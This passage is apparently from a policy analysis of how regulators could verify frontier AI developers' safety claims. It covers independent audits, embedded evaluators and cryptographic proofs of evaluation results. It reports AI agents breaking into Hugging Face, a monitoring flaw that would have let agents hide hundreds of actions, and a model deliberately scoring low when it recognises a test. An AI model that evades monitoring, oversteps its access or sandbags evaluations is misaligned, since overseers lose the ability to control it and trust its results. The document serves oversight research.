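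Speed is a harder problem. The FDA's standard review of a new drug takes about ten months after it accepts the application, and in that time a developer might replace its model twice. The agency tried a voucher programme that aimed to review some drugs in one to two months, but Liu calls the programme controversial and reports that the FDA has quietly shelved it. An AI regulator would have to work at roughly the programme's target speed all the time. If a one-to-two-month review of GPT-6 Astra had begun on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI first announced its doubts, the decision would have come between 7 September and 7 October, delaying the 3 September launch by four days to about five weeks.

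## Independent audits and the question of who pays the auditor

The FDA can check a sponsor's trial because it employs its own statisticians and inspectors. Few governments have enough qualified people to do the same for AI models, so Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act bill give much of the work to private auditors hired by the developer. An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to please the client. Four economists ran a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat to see what happens when a regulator removes that reason.

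### How factories bought clean reports

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify one that filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

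*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports suspiciously low audit prices. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Engineering colleges checked the auditors' reports by making unannounced visits and repeating the measurements. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the full limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

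An AI regulator could look for the same pattern in developers' scores. A cluster just below the thresholds would be suspicious, but a handful of companies releasing a few models a year might take a long time to produce enough results to reveal one.

### What happened when factories lost the choice

Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

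False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories they hadn't chosen.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of this fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting, since it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11.

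The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since over 70% of the regulator's responses to readings more than ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was under 10%.

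Every factory in the new system got the whole package of changes, so the experiment can't show which part made auditors more honest. The sample was too small to test each part separately. The pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it helped. But the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed then might have caused the rise.

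Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforce each other. In an invented AI example, a developer worth $15 million to its auditor would stay after a lenient report and leave after an honest one. The regulator repeats 20% of audits, detects every false report among them, fines the auditor, and makes sure it loses the client. A lenient auditor would still have an 80% chance of keeping the $15 million, worth $12 million on average, so the fine would have to exceed $60 million to make honesty more profitable. If the regulator rather than the developer chose the auditor, leniency wouldn't win any business and a much smaller fine would be enough.

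The Gujarat experiment is a better guide to AI than most examples from finance, because a polluting factory and a developer near a capability threshold both want a low number. But the auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures, whereas two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores from one model by using different harnesses. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would require an agreed reference test. Otherwise, auditors would earn more by guessing which harness the checker would use.

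### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for frontier developers, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical time | Access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
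| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of test logs, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring systems; collusion among several parties |
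| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers in general should start at level 1 and the most advanced companies should soon move up to level 2. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. With enough investment, level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, though they are unsure about both dates. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

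The rules on payment also get stricter at higher levels. At level 1, auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, they would also need income from other sources and would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3, the money would have to come from someone other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to developer-paid audits explored urgently, but the two levels they recommend for now would still permit the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where the audited companies paid their auditors.

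The cost of changing who pays for audits is too small to justify waiting for level 3. Suppose a central pool paid for 20 level 2 audits a year at $1 million each, and paid to repeat a fifth of them at the same price. The total would be $24 million a year, about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A small levy on the largest developers would cover it.

### Checking one claim at each level

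In the hypothetical California case, the developer claimed that its model was below its biological threshold, reporting a score of 41% on its laboratory problems against a threshold of 50%. Another of the developer's teams had scored 58% by removing the model's refusals and turning on search.

A level 1 auditor would run its own tests for a few weeks. It might get a score near 58% if the developer supplied a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and the auditor thought to give it search. With weaker elicitation, the auditor could honestly report that it had found no evidence the model was over the threshold. It probably wouldn't hear about the other team's result.

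At level 2, the auditor could repeat the published test and confirm the 41%, but that result would be accurate and still misleading. The auditor could also find the 58% in the logs, though at this level it sees only samples. If the developer had run 40 tests and the auditor examined the logs of ten chosen at random, it would have a 25% chance of including the one with the 58% result. Interviews with the biology team would improve its chances. Better still, it could ask for the highest score anyone had obtained on each threshold test and have a senior employee sign the answer.

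A level 3 auditor could read all the logs and the messages between the two teams, and should find the second test unless somebody had deleted the records. At level 4, tamper-evident records would make a deletion visible.

None of this would establish that 50% is the right threshold, or that laboratory troubleshooting is the right skill to test. It would help if auditors could set their own criteria instead of only checking the company's, as Brundage and colleagues want. But the science of evaluation limits all auditors. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, says it is very hard to make sure that results apply outside the test settings.

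### What outsiders could do at OpenAI last summer

Outside testing has mostly happened at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about capabilities and safeguards. On that description, the developer makes a claim and the outside tester helps check it.

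In August 2026, METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have based their report on incomplete evidence.

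OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Their candour is a good sign, but their admission shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as money.

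The two organisations ran a separate pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, each sending one researcher. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes several vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. The two researchers found these serious flaws in three weeks, which is the best evidence so far that inside access is worth having.

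OpenAI got a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary from METR and Redwood, which couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

### Embedded evaluators by December

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Unnamed sources told Reuters that both companies then sought strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

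Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was removed.

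On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
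| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with limited access |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access limited to what the task needs |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Access limited to what the task needs |
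| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Critics argue that OpenAI hasn't kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. He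 is right about the access, but Apollo did win a useful concession, since it can publicly describe the limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

The assignments also leave a gap for anyone enforcing a capability threshold, because none of the evaluators has the task of deciding whether a model is over a biological or cyber threshold. All four assignments at OpenAI concern how models behave and whether OpenAI can train and monitor them safely. At Anthropic, SecureBio's review is the most relevant to the claim "below our biological threshold", but SecureBio has the lowest of the company's three levels of access. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

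Staff also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators may miss the informal warnings that make working inside a company worthwhile.

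### Too few auditors and too many secrets

METR is working inside both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this job. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. If only three firms can test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, a developer assigned an auditor at random will often get the same one again.

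Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists, so that a good biology team wouldn't also have to understand computer security. A central pool with reliable fees could also attract more people. But the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would make the shortage worse at first, because many of the best candidates have recently worked for a developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. This would suit AI, where a regulator could assign an auditor for three years before rotating in another, although the auditor might grow too friendly with the developer.

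Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule covered whole organisations, METR would have to leave one of the two companies where it works and would depend more on the other. Applying the rule to individuals would protect secrets with less harm to METR's independence. Another proposal would have company employees watch evaluators work. This could make it hard for anyone to speak frankly, so METR has asked for private interviews with staff.

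Evaluation can be useful even under strict security. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood worked under escort on company devices that never left the building, and they found important flaws.

Companies may also have legal reasons to control what evaluators write. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". An evaluator's report on such an incident could become evidence in court, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask for more redactions. The contract or the law should therefore set limits on redaction before an investigation begins.

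### Dependence on the next invitation

The fee is the most obvious source of dependence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A critical report from Faculty could damage a much larger commercial relationship. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems a sensible minimum, since Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for other work than for its audit.

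Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This would remove the fee but leave the developer in charge of access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company sets the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one.

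Reputation offers some protection under the present system, because an evaluator with a public reputation would be foolish to lose it over one contract, and the few evaluators in AI are well known. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a concentrated market, but they think recent American experience shows that this isn't enough to keep reports reliable.

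The better solution is to take both decisions away from the developer. A regulator would assign the auditor, the pool would pay, and the law would guarantee access. Developers could object to an auditor over a real conflict of interest, but not over its previous findings. Connecticut has taken a small step in this direction. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a law it passed in May 2026 lets the state choose up to five verification organisations for a pilot that assesses AI systems against state standards. A pilot like this could compare assigned auditors with ones the developers chose, which nobody has yet done for AI.

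### Audits that only check paperwork

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Illinois's compliance audits are vulnerable to this because an auditor could find the required framework, signatures and test reports without running the model. Auditors in Gujarat also filed reports in the standard format, but many of the readings were false.

An audit of a capability threshold should therefore include some new measurements. The auditor could rerun part of the developer's test, try stronger elicitation, and give the regulator enough detail for another team to repeat the work. If the regulator repeated one audit in five without warning, as in Gujarat, an auditor who had only read the documents might be caught. A low fee can also be a warning sign. If level 2 work costs about $1 million and a firm offers it for $100,000, the regulator should ask which tests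 the firm plans to leave out.

Even a careful audit goes out of date. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and use the evaluator tested, with a new assessment when the developer updates the model. This would be expensive unless developers could make small, planned updates without a full new assessment, as the FDA allows for medical devices that contain AI.

Someone also has to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator considered the old audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its reviews of them were mostly a formality. Factory owners then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them. They lost, but an AI developer could make the same complaint about a state that never acted on the audit reports it received.

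## Technical proof that a reported evaluation was run

An auditor who wants to repeat a developer's test needs access to the model, and few developers will hand over the weights. If the auditor sends the developer its questions instead, the questions may enter the next model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. The European Commission can order a developer to stop logging its tests, but it cannot easily check whether the developer obeyed. Secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and reruns of logged work can each reduce how much the two sides have to trust each other.

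### One test from start to finish

In the hypothetical California case, the developer promised strict safeguards for any model that solves at least half of 200 laboratory problems. Suppose a regulator wants to test the developer's model on 200 new problems that it has written and wants to keep secret. The procedure here is close to the one in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

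The developer first publishes a *hash* of the model's weights, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Publishing the hash therefore commits the developer to one model without revealing its weights. The regulator then adds a long random number to its test set and publishes the hash of the combined file. The random number prevents the developer from guessing the questions and hashing the guess to see whether it matches. Once both hashes are public, the developer can't swap in a weaker model, nor the regulator harder questions.

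Both sides also approve the scoring code, which fixes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals. They then start a *secure enclave*, an isolated area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer has built a secret key into the chip and published a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it is loading and signs the hash, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Each side checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hash with the one it expected.

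If everything matches, the developer and the regulator encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them, and upload them. The enclave confirms that the files match the published hashes and runs the scoring code with no network connection. If the model solves 116 problems, the chip signs a single record:

(hash of the weights, hash of the test set, hash of the scoring code, 116 out of 200)

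The enclave posts this record to a public log, shuts down and loses the key to its memory. Anyone can check the signature and confirm that the committed model scored 58%, even though the developer hasn't seen the questions and the regulator hasn't seen the weights.

The enclave's lack of a network connection would be a problem for this test, because the California model reached 58% only with search turned on. A live search would send parts of the secret questions to outside websites, so the two sides would have to load a fixed collection of reference material into the enclave instead.

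### Enclaves in practice

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, using ordinary processors instead of AI chips. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and compressed its weights to four bits each to save memory. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the AI chip, a difference of about 48 times. Most of the extra cost came from the slow processors, and the enclave itself only about doubled the price.

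AI chips now have their own enclaves, which add much less overhead. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), puts it at less than 7% for a model with eight billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that these enclaves couldn't extend across several chips, as large models require. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that can protect a model spread across several chips because it also encrypts the links between them. Trask and colleagues still list tests across many machines, which the largest models would need, as future work.

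Trask and colleagues ran what they believe is the first enclave test of one organisation's proprietary model on another's closed benchmark. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one Nvidia H100 chip. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only GPT-2, a very small and old model, and five rows of a dataset. Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5%, and think legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

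An enclave's user normally has to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that checked the attestation. Some of the code that ran the model was also proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from source code to confirm the hash. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, which was reasonable for a pilot. A regulator enforcing a capability threshold should insist on a cloud that the developer doesn't own.

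Physical access is another reason to avoid the developer's own data centre. According to the survey, enclave designs have increasingly favoured speed, even when this weakens resistance to physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing AI chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on chips from different manufacturers. This would make the score more trustworthy, but a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the weights and the questions.

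Whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off. If the developer launched it and received the score first, the developer could repeat the test until it got a score it liked. The public log should therefore record every launch, including those that produced no result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. The developer expresses the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations and commits to the values in them. Checking every equation would take too long, so the proof system combines them into polynomials and checks those at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If a false calculation produces a polynomial of degree 1,000, and the check uses one of 2^124 possible points,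 the chance of missing the error is at most:

1,000 / 2^124 ≈ 5 × 10^−35

Random masks prevent the checked values from revealing the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to prove a benchmark score this way. The developer attaches a proof to each answer, and every proof contains the same hash of the weights. The developer can then publish all the answers with their proofs, or publish only the final score with one further proof that covers it. The second option would be safer for a biology test. The method was far too slow for real use at the time. Proving one token from a language model with just 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes.

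Anthropic's FlashProve, a research prototype released in November 2026, works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. That takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. For a test with 200 problems of that length, generating the proofs would take:

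200 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 1,860 seconds

That is about half an hour, after a one-time setup of 39 minutes, and checking them would take just under an hour. A regulator could easily spend that long on an occasional legal test. The length limit is a bigger problem, because the question and answer together must fit in 1,024 tokens. A model that reasons at length about a laboratory problem could use many times that.

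*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove up to 16,384 tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a 4,096-token answer costs 6.4 cents, so proving 200 such answers would cost $12.80. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it is better suited to open models, whose weights are already public.

Solberg also points out that FlashProve accepts an answer as valid even if someone has cut it short. A developer that wanted to score below a capability threshold could therefore stop the model just before it reached the solution. Sable also proves that the model stopped when it was supposed to, and that any random choices came from a seed the developer didn't pick.

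Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and its answers can differ from the original's. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred tokens, and none matched in full. In Solberg's tests of two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than the originals on two standard benchmarks. A similar drop could lower a model's score from 51% to just under a 50% threshold, so a regulator should measure the difference and allow for it.

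A zero-knowledge proof can keep the weights secret from the regulator, but the developer still sees the questions because it runs the model on its own computers. The regulator could withhold the questions until the developer has committed to its weights. This would protect the result for that model, but the regulator would need new questions for the next one.

A much faster method checks only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer commit to all the intermediate values and then reveal a few randomly chosen paths through the model. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove the model's calculation. But each check reveals some of the weights, and a few random checks could miss a small change to the calculation.

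### Rerunning a sample of the log

The most conventional method is to keep good records and rerun part of the evaluation. The developer logs each attempt with its prompt, settings and answer, and publishes a hash of the log as soon as the test ends, so that it can't change the log later without detection. The regulator then picks attempts at random, and someone with access to the model runs them again.

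If the developer altered 5% of the attempts in a long log before publishing the hash, the chance that 60 random reruns include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If it altered only 1%, the chance drops to 45%, and the regulator would need about 300 reruns to get back to 95%.

A developer needs to falsify very few results to hide that a model has crossed a threshold if its score is close to that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a test of 200 problems. Changing a score from 58% to 41% means falsifying 34 results, and rerunning just 20 problems chosen at random would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. But if the model solved exactly 100 problems, falsifying one result would put it below the threshold, and rerunning 60 problems would include that result only 30% of the time. For scores near the threshold, the regulator should rerun the whole test.

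These figures assume that an honest record always reproduces exactly, which is often false. Models usually choose some of their words at random. Solberg notes that even with the same random seed, rounding differs with the software and with how many requests the chip processes together. If one token changes, every later token can change.

Suppose 10% of honest attempts come out differently when rerun. An honest developer would have about six mismatches in 60 reruns. A developer that had altered 5% of its records would have about nine, which an honest developer could easily get by chance. If the regulator investigated only at 11 or more mismatches, it would wrongly suspect an honest developer about 3% of the time and catch the dishonest one only about 25% of the time, compared with 95% if honest attempts always came out the same when rerun.

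Several methods can recover the lost power. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the developer stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. A checker with a copy of the model runs the logged text through it and compares fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. In its own tests, *TOPLOC* reports no false alarms and no missed changes to the model, prompt or precision. Solberg's whole-number software avoids the rounding problem by producing the same answer every time. It generated text slightly faster than a common compressed format when handling one request, and at 79% of that format's speed when handling 32 requests.

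A fingerprint may not reveal that a developer ran each problem ten times and logged only the worst answer, because the model did produce that answer. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the random seeds after the developer commits to its weights.

Someone also has to hold the weights during the reruns. Scher and Thiergart discuss a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order" between rival countries. Within one country, a regulator could send inspectors to the developer or do the reruns in an enclave.

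| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Sampled reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 | FlashProve, with a 400-billion-parameter model | TOPLOC, with storage figures for an eight-billion-parameter model |
| Extra computing | Less than 5% | About 72 to 94 times normal use | At most 30% of the original test, for 60 reruns out of 200 |
| What the regulator must trust | The chip maker, the cloud company and the enclave's software | The cryptography and the checking software | Whoever does the reruns, and that the log is complete |
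| Can the developer see the questions? | No | Yes | Yes |

Enclaves are currently the best choice for a hidden test of a proprietary model, mainly because the other methods reveal the questions. Reruns are better for checking tests that the developer has already run.

### A genuine proof of a weak test

The California developer could have obtained a valid signature for its misleading 41% by running the same weak test inside the enclave. The signed record would include a hash of the code that set the test conditions, but it wouldn't show that those conditions were inadequate.

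Scoring choices can also change a signed result. On a general knowledge test, Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model scored 51.4%, or 57.4% if they left out answers their software couldn't read. The enclave would have signed either figure. A regulator should therefore write or approve the scoring code and publish as much of it as it safely can. Independent experts should review the secret questions, because the public can't judge whether they test the right skill.

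An enclave that releases only a final score is poorly suited to finding the best way to elicit a model's capabilities, because skilled testers do this by reading the model's answers, working out why it failed and trying something else. They could do this first with ordinary access and practice problems, then use the enclave for the final test. If a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, the enclave will still report the low score.

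A signature also doesn't stop a developer from choosing which results to report. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. The regulator still needs a complete list of tests and needs to know which version the developer sells.

### Checking the model that customers use

A signed score applies only to the weights whose hash appears in the record. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the developer also serve customers from an enclave. Before answering customers, the enclave would hash its loaded weights and refuse to run if the hash didn't match that of the tested model. Each reply would come with an attestation linking it to the score. The check should cover the software as well as the weights, since a developer could otherwise test the model with code that weakens its answers.

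Some of this technology is already in commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a model in an enclave and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Customers can verify that policy themselves.

A developer could instead prove which model produced individual replies. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists this among the uses Anthropic suggests for FlashProve, including by regulators that allow companies to serve only approved models. Proving every reply would be very expensive, but South and colleagues suggest random challenges, in which the developer answers normally and produces a proof only if someone asks for one. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1%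 to the computing bill. If the developer secretly sent 5% of requests to a different model, 60 random challenges would detect it about 95% of the time.

The regulator would have to challenge replies to ordinary customers, since a developer could serve the tested model to the regulator's own account. The developer would also have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check, because honest replies from the normal version could fail an exact check. Ticong reports that Anthropic hasn't announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

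Frequent updates cause another difficulty because even a trivial change to the weights produces a new hash. Schnabl and colleagues handle compression, a common change, by running it inside an enclave that signs the hashes of the original and compressed models. This proves where the compressed model came from, but someone still has to decide whether the old score applies to it.

None of these checks would work on a model that the developer uses only internally, because no customer receives its replies. A regulator would need inspectors or attested hardware inside the company to find out which weights are running there.
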